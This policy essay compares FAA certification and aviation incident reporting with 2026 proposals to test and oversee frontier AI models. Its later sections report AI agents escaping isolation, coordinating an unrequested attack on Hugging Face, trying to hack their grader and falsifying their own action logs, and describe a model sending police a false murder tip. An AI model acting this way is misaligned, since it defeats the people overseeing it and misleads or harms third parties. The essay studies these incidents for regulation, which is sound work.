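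In January 2024 a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in midair. Nobody died. The panel, known as a door plug, filled an opening for an exit that the airline did not need. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel during a repair and closed it without the bolts that held it in place. The design was sound, so a better design review would not have helped. Delegation of the final inspection cannot explain the accident either, because the FAA had approved every new MAX itself since 2019, including this one. By the final inspection, the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts should have been.

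The FAA then limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) describes how the agency later relaxed its controls. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks doing the final checks on the 737 MAX and the 787, a larger airliner. The FAA had taken over the 787's approvals in 2022 because of production faults. Boeing's and the FAA's inspectors reached similar findings. In July 2026, the agency let Boeing do all the final checks again, after an eight-month review described in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026). By then the MAX production limit had risen to 47 a month.

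Boeing thus regained the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. This is separate from the authority to make findings about a design, which was at issue with MCAS. The head of the FAA said government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production, and the missing bolts suggest that this is a better use of their time. In October 2026, the FAA also approved the 737-10, the largest version of the MAX, after years of delay (Holloway, 2026, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*).

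### Whether the case discredits the FAA as a model

Critics of the FAA can point out that the MAX apparently complied with its rules. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no breach of regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argues that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the regulatory system is at fault. It also blames regulatory capture, citing cases where FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing, for example over the MAX's rudder cables. In an internal FAA survey, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. However, only a quarter of staff in the wider safety organization replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

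A similar failure had occurred earlier with the Boeing 787, which the FAA grounded in 2013 after batteries on two aircraft caught fire. The NTSB investigated one of the fires and found that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had missed the omission.

Defenders of certification can reply that the FAA had weakened a system that used to work. The ODA let Boeing choose the representatives and loosened their ties to the agency. In February 2017, a month before the MAX was certified, unions representing the FAA's engineers and inspectors warned that a planned reorganization would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They also argued that a company with a large financial stake would not always judge its own designs correctly.

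The safety record is weak evidence that heavy delegation did no harm. American airlines had just one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when the ODA was in full effect, but many of the aircraft flying in those years had been certified under the older arrangement.

The FAA did not delegate the two MCAS safety analyses until the last few months of certification, and it still did not learn about the ten-second reaction in the simulator. Ending delegation would not by itself have given the agency that information. The defenders seem right that the FAA had too few engineers and had lost touch with its representatives. But it already depended on Boeing for information before the ODA, and a new agency built on the FAA's older methods would have the same problem.

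A regulator that knows much less than the firm cannot ask about a danger it has never heard of, and it tends to rely on the firm's description when deciding how closely to look. Boeing presented MCAS as a small addition to an old function, which influenced how closely the FAA examined it. Requiring firms to report bad test results without being asked would help, but this is difficult to enforce because the regulator may never find out what a firm left out. The committee had 18 months and an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and it began only after both crashes.

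The firm's own engineers are the best remaining source of information. At Boeing, some of them asked the right questions more than two years before the first crash, but nobody outside the company heard them. It would help if the regulator appointed these engineers and could protect them from their managers. Some proposals would have private evaluators test AI models. Those evaluators would face a similar conflict of interest if developers chose and paid them.

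Boeing also expanded MCAS only a year before certification, without updating the system's failure analysis. The regulator of a product that changes often must decide which changes require a new analysis, and it will usually depend on the firm to report the changes.

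## The 2026 proposals to test AI models as the FAA tests aircraft

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed FAA-style regulation that would let the government block or reverse the release of a dangerous frontier model. Anthropic published a detailed framework with the essay, and OpenAI and the White House issued their own plans that month. The plans differ most over who could stop a release and on what grounds.

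### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on a computer) and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue and spending thresholds would leave out start-ups and universities. Because dangerous models may need less computing power in the future, an agency would review the criteria every year and might eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on what a model can do.

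The rules concern four risks. A model might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or its developer might lose control of it. The fourth is automated AI research, which Anthropic includes because it could make the other three worse.

Developers would test their own models for these risks and publish a summary of the results. They would also publish an account of how they manage risk and a report every six months on the overall danger from their models. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to engage at least one third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests models or audits their safety measures. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk.

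This is much looser than aircraft certification. The developer must publish test results when it releases a model and must hire an evaluator "regularly", but nobody outside the company has to approve the model first. Anthropic treats the power to stop a model as an open question and offers lawmakers a range of options. Under the main option, an agency could act if the developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or had too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

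Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. A law might require it to sue in court instead of issuing orders, or might forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. Under the second restriction, the agency could not act against a model its engineers thought dangerous if the developer and the evaluator both thought it safe and had completed their paperwork. An airliner stays on the ground until the FAA is satisfied, but a model under this framework could be sold until someone established one of the listed grounds for stopping it.

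Amodei would accept either a government agency as the tester or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Anthropic's framework starts with private evaluators and treats a government tester as something to build over time. It acknowledges that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and that developers may shop for the most lenient one. To counter such shopping, an agency could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common industry fund could pay them. Under the ODA, Boeing could choose the people who checked its work, and random assignment would deny AI developers that power. But Anthropic suggests it only as an option for an agency, mainly when the stakes are high.

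Amodei does not say in his essay what the stricter rules would be if AI came to resemble material for a nuclear weapon. His example of a danger that might call for them is severe biological risk, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse than one caused by a cyberattack.

### Who could stop a release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, proposes a weaker evaluator. The evaluator would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests some models by agreement with their developers. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether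 to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

These are roughly the powers of the NTSB, which makes recommendations it cannot enforce. But the NTSB makes them after a crash, when the public can see what went wrong, and a warning about a disaster that has not happened would probably be less persuasive. OpenAI's plan is also in tension with its own principle that no one company should decide the pace of AI.

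President Trump signed an executive order on AI the same day. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would fall outside the arrangement. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Congress could still create such a requirement.

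In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. They would report any serious danger to the department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls, and it would have to threaten at least $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other federal agency would be able to suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

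Several advocates of AI safety thought the draft worse than having no new law. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collected their objections. The evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim found some merit in the draft, including its rules on company security, but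 judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July that sets standards for evaluators.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objected that a company circulating a bill is in effect telling lawmakers what it would accept. Cimino conceded that the language on state laws was not precise enough, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite it.

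By the end of November, Amodei was asking for considerably more. He had already argued, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the industry's overall pace. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the testers would be government agencies or organizations they license. The government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. In a passage that Mowshowitz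 (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also now wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI | Nobody |
| Anthropic's framework, June | The developer, then a third-party evaluator | An agency, or a court at its request |
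| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge |
| Amodei's principles, November | Agencies or evaluators they license | The government, under a set procedure |

Some states already go further than the federal government. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI proposes annual audits nationwide to check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework and internal controls. Such an audit resembles the FAA's inspection of a factory's quality control more than its approval of a design. A company could pass even if the procedures it followed were poor. Both OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's October draft would override state laws on frontier safety, including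 Illinois's.

### The elements of certification and their AI counterparts

Aircraft certification combines several elements, and the AI proposals reproduce some of them much better than others.

| Element | Aircraft | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Design standard | Part 25, plus special conditions for novel features | None; each developer writes its own safety framework |
| Quantified target | A maximum frequency for each level of harm | A level of harm, with no frequency |
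| Known failure modes | Engineers trace the effects of faults in individual parts | Evaluators test for a few broad dangers |
| Independent findings | FAA staff, or company staff the FAA authorizes | Third-party evaluators, perhaps licensed |
| Recall | Airworthiness directives and groundings | Limits on use, if the developer still controls the model |

The missing design standard is the most serious gap. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, observes that no safety or security standards exist for frontier models. It argues against imposing any for now, doubting that policymakers could design them. Under Anthropic's framework, each developer would write its own rules and certify annually that it had followed them. An evaluator could criticize those rules but would have no agreed standard to judge them by.

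Amodei avoids fixed standards because, he writes, any rigid list of requirements tends to go wrong, as Anthropic has found with its own voluntary safety policy. Items that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A law is also much harder to revise than a company policy. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a poor one against letting an agency write and revise them, as the FAA does when it sets special conditions for a new kind of aircraft. The October draft, however, never allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

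The FAA's target for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, specifies both how severe the harm is and how often it may occur. The October draft specifies only the severity. Its figures are typical of American AI bills, which set their thresholds at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A judge would still have to decide how probable that harm must be. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes the test as whether a model would "imminently risk" the harm, and two judges could easily disagree about whether a one-in-a-hundred chance meets it.

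The burden of proof also differs. An aircraft manufacturer must show that any failure likely to kill even two people is rare enough. Under the October draft, the government would have to show that a model threatened more than 50 people. Anthropic could fairly answer that nobody can calculate the probability of such failures for a model, so a company that had to prove its model safe could never release anything. That may be true, but it weakens the comparison with the FAA, which approves an aircraft only if the manufacturer can show that it is safe.

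The concept of a failure mode is also hard to apply to AI models. Engineers can trace an aircraft failure to a faulty part, but Anthropic's four risks are kinds of harm, and nobody can trace them to a faulty part of a model. In two of them, biological weapons and cyberattacks, the model may be working exactly as its user intends. Aircraft certification mostly assumes that the crew is trying to fly safely, so it offers little guidance on a product that becomes dangerous by following a malicious user's instructions.

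Loss of control looks more like a malfunction, but it creates a problem for testing. The incidents that Anthropic would make developers report include a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. According to Amodei, the agents in the Hugging Face attack also tried to hack into the system that graded their performance. Unlike a hydraulic pump, a frontier model may behave better when it is being tested, so a good test result is weaker evidence for a model than for a pump.

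The FAA is itself considering machine learning because manufacturers want to use it in aircraft. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed once they enter service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in use. A certificate suits learned systems better because it covers a fixed design. A frontier model is a learned system if its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it responds, stay the same after release. An evaluator can then at least test the same model that the public will use. If the model kept learning, the test results would gradually go out of date.

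Even when each model's weights are fixed, developers often release new versions and change the safeguards around old ones. This raises the question of which changes need a new review. The same question arose with MCAS, the software Boeing expanded without redoing its safety analysis. OpenAI wants clear thresholds but does not propose any. Anthropic would require a new published assessment when a model is "materially more capable" than the developer's earlier ones, or when it has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The developer would usually be the first to judge what is material, just as Boeing judged which parts of its aircraft had changed.

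The proposals come closer to aviation on independent findings. Anthropic already submits its models to CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release. The June framework would give evaluators access to documents and models. Amodei later went further, proposing embedded evaluators who would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and would report incidents. He takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. An embedded evaluator at Boeing might have heard about the test pilot's slow reaction in the simulator, but several of the company's authorized representatives knew about it and the FAA still did not. Embedded evaluators would therefore need to be independent of the company and have someone outside it to report to.

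AI models are in one respect easier to recall than aircraft. Many run on computers that the developer controls, so the developer could withdraw a model everywhere within hours, while an airline has to bring each aircraft in for repair. But the proposed legal process for AI would be much slower. The FAA can ground a fleet on its own authority, whereas under the October draft the Commerce Department would have to win in court first. To shorten the wait, Anthropic's June framework suggested letting an agency impose a temporary restriction that would lapse unless a court upheld it. No government could recall a model whose weights people had already downloaded or stolen, which is why the framework also demands strong security at the companies, including regular attempts to break into their own systems.

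### Objections and replies

#### Capture

Critics suspect that large AI companies want regulation because they can shape it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A general slowdown might well benefit whichever company was ahead when it began.

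Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt small companies, which largely resolves the concern that expensive rules would keep small rivals out. The October draft suggests a different kind of capture, in which a company writes rules too weak to constrain it. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a firm that the government had recently targeted and that wanted protection. Fear of arbitrary officials is reasonable, and Amodei had asked from the start for safeguards against political favoritism. But a legislature can protect companies from favoritism and still let the agency set standards, by requiring equal treatment and quick appeals, both of which were in Anthropic's June framework.

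Amodei's November essay partly answers the charge. He wrote that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. He also opposed weakening companies' legal liability for harm and argued that complying with AI regulation should not shield them from lawsuits. Those positions could cost Anthropic money. However, they are principles in an essay, and the October draft showed how much principles can change when they are written into a bill.

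#### Delay

The argument over delay has mostly been about how many days the government should have with a model. A draft of the executive order in May would have given it up to 90 days, and some in the industry pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order set the period at 30 days. These periods are short by the standards of aviation, where Boeing waited years for approval of the 737-10.

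Amodei shares some of the worry about slow regulators. In his June essay he compares AI to drugs, but he also complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation. He wants regulators to move faster on medicines that AI helps discover. He sees no contradiction, because he thinks the main danger is delay for those medicines and harm for AI itself.

OpenAI would let a developer release its model if the evaluator misses the deadline. That would stop an agency from blocking a model by doing nothing. But the models hardest to assess are the most likely to overrun the deadline, and Congress could make the requirement meaningless by underfunding CAISI. Extending the deadline when the evaluator gives a written reason would address inaction by officials with less risk.

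By the autumn Amodei had come to see delay as part of the purpose of testing. Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's aims match what its developers intend. Whether someone sees a month of testing as a benefit or a drawback depends on whether they accept his reasons for slowing down, and the history of aviation cannot settle whether those reasons are right.

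#### Open-weight and foreign models

A civil aircraft needs a certificate to fly in the United States, even if a foreign company built it. AI models are harder to keep out, because anyone can copy a model's weights once a foreign developer publishes them, and an American agency has little power over that developer. Strict testing in the United States might therefore put American companies at a disadvantage and still leave the public exposed to untested foreign models.

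Amodei answers that the United States can slow China by other means. He proposes blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, denying Chinese firms remote access to data centers, protecting model weights from theft, and cracking down on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a better one. With a large enough lead, American companies could take the time to test their models. OpenAI also proposes forbidding federal agencies to use frontier systems that have not been through a recognized safety evaluation, so developers of untested models would at least lose some customers.

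None of this would recall a model that people can already download. Anthropic acknowledges this in the second half of its framework, which recommends defences that work whatever the source of an attack, such as screening orders for synthetic genes, stockpiling protective equipment and hardening widely used software. If open-weight models reach a dangerous level of ability soon after the leading companies' models do, testing will mainly provide time to build those defences. Open-weight models therefore limit what testing could achieve, but they are not a reason to leave the most capable models untested in the meantime.

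#### Testing before a standard exists

If nobody knows what a safe model looks like, a mandatory test may produce a meaningless certificate, which could even do harm by reassuring the public. Anthropic and OpenAI reply that the government should start with modest requirements and add to them as the science improves. OpenAI would make CAISI's evaluations compulsory only after the agency had built its expertise, and Anthropic suggests lawmakers could begin with lighter enforcement.

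The early history of aviation partly supports this reply. The Department of Commerce began to certify aircraft within a year or so of the 1926 Act, and the FAA did not adopt its one-in-a-billion guidance until 1982. Regulators developed their standards by certifying aircraft and studying the ones that crashed. They could learn from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people. The same method would be far too dangerous for a threat like an engineered pandemic, where the first accident might be the worst. For such risks, an evaluator would have to learn from tests and from failures that did no great harm.

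Testing without a standard can still be useful if nobody treats it as certification. If an evaluator found that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, that would be important to know even if no rule defined how much help was too much. But evaluators need a standard before they can call a model safe, because the standard would set how much they must search for dangers before reaching that conclusion.

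#### Use inside the company

An FAA for AI that controlled only releases would miss a growing part of the danger, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. A model might escape its developer's control, or help build a more dangerous successor, without ever being released.

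The June proposals dealt with this mainly through disclosure. Anthropic proposed that developers' risk reports cover internal models substantially riskier than their public ones. OpenAI proposed that certified outside assessors periodically examine powerful internal models. Amodei did not call for a government power to block internal use and training until November. He also suggested a waiting period before a much more capable new model could help improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a version of this, keeping each new model out of such research for 14 days after training.

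Amodei does not mention that a prototype aircraft also needs the FAA's permission to fly. The FAA gives it through an experimental certificate, which can restrict where the aircraft flies and who may be on board. An equivalent for AI would allow a company to use an unreleased model under set conditions, for instance without access to the internet or to the systems that train its successors. Compliance would be harder to check than in aviation, where an inspector can see whether a prototype has taken off. To find out how a company is using a model on its own computers, a regulator would need people inside the company or reliable records of what the model did.

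## Aviation's accident investigations and confidential reports

No certification process can foresee every failure, least of all a misunderstanding between a pilot and an air traffic controller. Aviation has two main ways of learning from the failures that certification misses. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes. After a mistake or a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not), the people involved can report it confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

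### How the NTSB works

In 1975 Congress cut the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) remaining ties to the Department of Transportation. The department contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose rules or controllers may have contributed to a crash the NTSB is investigating. The NTSB makes no rules, so it has none to defend when it looks for causes.

The board's work starts from agreed definitions. Federal rules define an accident as an event between boarding and leaving the aircraft that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. An injury is serious if, for example, it requires more than 48 hours in hospital. The aircraft's operator must notify the board of an accident immediately. Operators must also report certain incidents even when nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls.

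NTSB investigators can take custody of the wreckage, subpoena documents and question witnesses. They recover one recorder that logs the aircraft's movements and another that captures cockpit sound. The manufacturer, the airline, the unions and the FAA usually take part because they know the aircraft and its operation best. These participants may not send lawyers or insurers, and the board alone decides the probable cause. The NTSB therefore depends on companies for expertise, much as the FAA does, but it controls the investigation.

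The board does not assign liability, and its reports cannot be used in lawsuits for damages, although the parties can use the underlying facts. The FAA must answer the board's recommendations, but it may reject them or take years to act on them. It took 25 years to act on those about the rudder systems of future airliners.

Accident investigations can lead to changes in crew training as well as in aircraft design. In 1978 an airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, killing 10 people, after the rest of the crew failed to make clear to the captain how little was left. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* describes how that crash inspired training in teamwork and in speaking up to a superior, which flight crews now have to take. The FAA would not have discovered the need for this training by checking the aircraft's design.

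### TWA 514 and the warning that did not spread

On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 diverted to Dulles because of strong winds at Washington National Airport. A controller cleared the crew for the approach. The pilots took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet, but that altitude was safe only on a later part of the route, beyond some high ground. The Boeing 727 hit Mount Weather in Virginia, 25 nautical miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people on board.

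The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) gives the crew's decision to descend too early as the probable cause. It also cites unclear air traffic control procedures, which had left pilots and controllers with different ideas of who was responsible for keeping the aircraft above the terrain. The FAA ran air traffic control, so it would have had to criticize itself if it had investigated the accident.

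Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not hear about it. US Deadly Events' *TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA* quotes the board's regret that the incident had not been open to "uninhibited reporting" and investigation, which might have spread the warning in time. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, a similar warning from another reactor failed to reach the people who needed it.

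The failure to share information, the usual explanation for the TWA 514 crash, was only part of the problem. According to the same account, both TWA and the US Air Force had told the FAA that pilots might misunderstand "cleared for the approach" and descend too soon, so the FAA already knew about the general danger. Learning of the United incident would have shown it exactly where the danger was and how close it had come to killing people, but someone at the FAA would still have had to act.

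### What happens to a report

The FAA opened its own reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over them, to collect the reports.

At least two analysts, typically experienced pilots or controllers, read each report. If it concerns an accident or a crime, NASA passes it to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends an anonymous alert to the FAA or anyone else who can deal with it. The analysts may telephone the reporter for details. They then remove names and anything else that might identify the reporter, return the identification slip as proof of filing, and add reports to a publicly searchable database.

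The FAA may not use these reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar records, a pilot who reported it to NASA within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the violation may go on record. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not reveal a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Pilots therefore have a strong reason to report an honest mistake if they fear that someone else noticed it.

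Pilots are by far the heaviest users. In a single month, March 1996, NASA ASRS (1996) counted 2,568 reports:

| Reporter | Reports |
|---|---|
| Airline pilots | 1,815 |
| Other civilian pilots | 637 |
| Controllers | 83 |
| Cabin crew, mechanics, military and others | 33 |

Pilots sent about 95% of the reports to NASA's confidential reporting system. The system is good for finding confusing charts and misheard instructions, but poor for learning what happens in a design office. Engineers like those at Boeing who had doubts about MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, did not normally write to NASA.

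### How much safer the reports made flying

The strongest claim for shared learning comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which American airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed in the late 1990s. Its members study accidents and incidents together, estimate which safety measures would prevent the most deaths, and agree to adopt them. The team says the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

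Some of that fall would have happened anyway. By Arnold Barnett's figures, the risk to passengers worldwide roughly halved from one decade to the next over about the same period. If American risk would also have halved without the team, 50 of every 100 deaths would have remained. In fact 17 did, so the team's measures account for at most the further fall from 50 to 17, or about two-thirds. The comparison is crude because the two sets of figures measure risk differently and some of the team's safety measures spread abroad.

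The team also started after an unusually bad year. In 1996 two crashes, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, killed 340 people. If the starting rate includes that year, the rate would probably have fallen even if nobody had done anything. Fatal airline crashes in the United States are so rare that a single crash can change the rate a great deal.

The effect of confidential reports is even harder to isolate, because the team also used crash investigations and other data. The crash of TWA 514 led to several changes at once. Werfelman (2024), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, lists calls for devices that warn of approaching terrain, changes in how controllers speak to pilots, and confidential reporting. AOPA, the American association of private pilots, credits the first two with much of today's higher level of safety. The number of reports does not measure the system's effect either, because it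 depends on how many people choose to write. The main argument for the system is that it cheaply collects warnings that would otherwise go unreported. That seems a sufficient reason to run one, but it does not justify promising AI companies an 83% fall in any kind of harm.

### Reporting schemes for AI

Proposals to copy the system for AI go back several years. The World Economic Forum article suggested a confidential database where AI professionals could raise concerns, and a separate one for users and others affected by AI.

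An MIT-led team made a more detailed proposal for AI in health care. Ouyang reports that the team would give clinicians limited immunity, like that of pilots, when they report unsafe AI tools, and would create an independent auditor similar to the NTSB. This part of the aviation model suits clinicians because they hold licences, they often see the harm themselves, and many keep quiet about errors for fear of punishment. The team also notes that Congress took decades to build a system in which one body investigates and another enforces.

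A promise not to suspend licences would not encourage engineers at an AI company to report problems, because they need no licence to do their work. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs or being sued for revealing company secrets, so a reporting system would have to protect them from their employer. California's law on frontier models already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Aviation also offers companies limited immunity. An airline that promptly discloses and fixes its own violation can often avoid an FAA fine, but victims can still sue it.

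Alejandro Ortega's *AI Threats to National Security Can Be Countered Through an Incident Regime* (2025) proposes compulsory reports instead, drawing on the rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to explain in writing why it did not threaten national security. The developer would later have to notify a government agency of incidents, and the agency would help change the developer's safety procedures. The written case could also help define what counts as an incident, because an event that contradicted one of its claims would clearly need to be reported.

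California requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. California's definition mainly covers events that cause death or injury, or in which a catastrophic risk materializes. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most near misses would fall outside the definition. A similar threshold in aviation would have required a report of the TWA 514 crash but not of the United near miss six weeks earlier.

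### The Hugging Face break-in and its investigators

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI's software scored the test, so that they could cheat.

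METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the nearest thing to an NTSB report on the incident. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 unredacted records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

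The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, most of them about what the agents did and why. They did not examine how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. A similarly limited investigation of TWA 514 might have established only that the crew descended too early, not that air traffic control procedures had misled them.

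OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and editing decisions, although it stands by its findings. The NTSB does not have this worry because it does not need an invitation to investigate.

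A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted OpenAI to grant "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". If it didn't, the commenter wanted legislators to consider compelling companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents. The request for access seems right. An investigator should also be able to decide what to withhold without the company's consent. Editorial independence need not mean publishing everything, since the NTSB protects trade secrets and cockpit recordings.

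Legal access would not have guaranteed accurate records. A pilot can sometimes switch off a flight recorder but cannot easily falsify its data. Some AI agents, however, had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR estimates that more than 7% of the records it reviewed contained false entries. The false entries it found were small and easy to spot. METR found no successful larger deception but could not rule one out.

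There was also far too much material for the investigators to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had itself taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted it. They therefore lost one of the few advantages that people investigating AI incidents have over aviation investigators, the ability to put the same model in the same situation again and see what it does.

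*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that voluntary incident databases usually lack sensitive evidence, such as an agent's written reasoning, which makes causes hard to find. It groups possible causes into the system itself, including its training data; the circumstances, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document; and errors of understanding, such as misreading a user's request. It recommends that developers keep activity logs, technical documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators. A rule requiring this would do for AI roughly what the requirement to carry recorders does for aircraft, provided that the agents cannot alter the logs.

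### Incidents that nobody notices

Everyone knows when an airliner has crashed, and usually at least one pilot knows when it has nearly crashed, but an AI agent's mistake can go unnoticed by anyone. On July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen websites sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had not noticed the tip themselves because it had gone into their records as spam.

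Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the nine days, since California's deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident. Reporting in nine days would meet California's deadline but not New York's, though a tip that was caught by a spam filter and injured nobody would probably not count as a critical incident. To shorten the 72 days, a law would have to require companies to monitor what their agents do.

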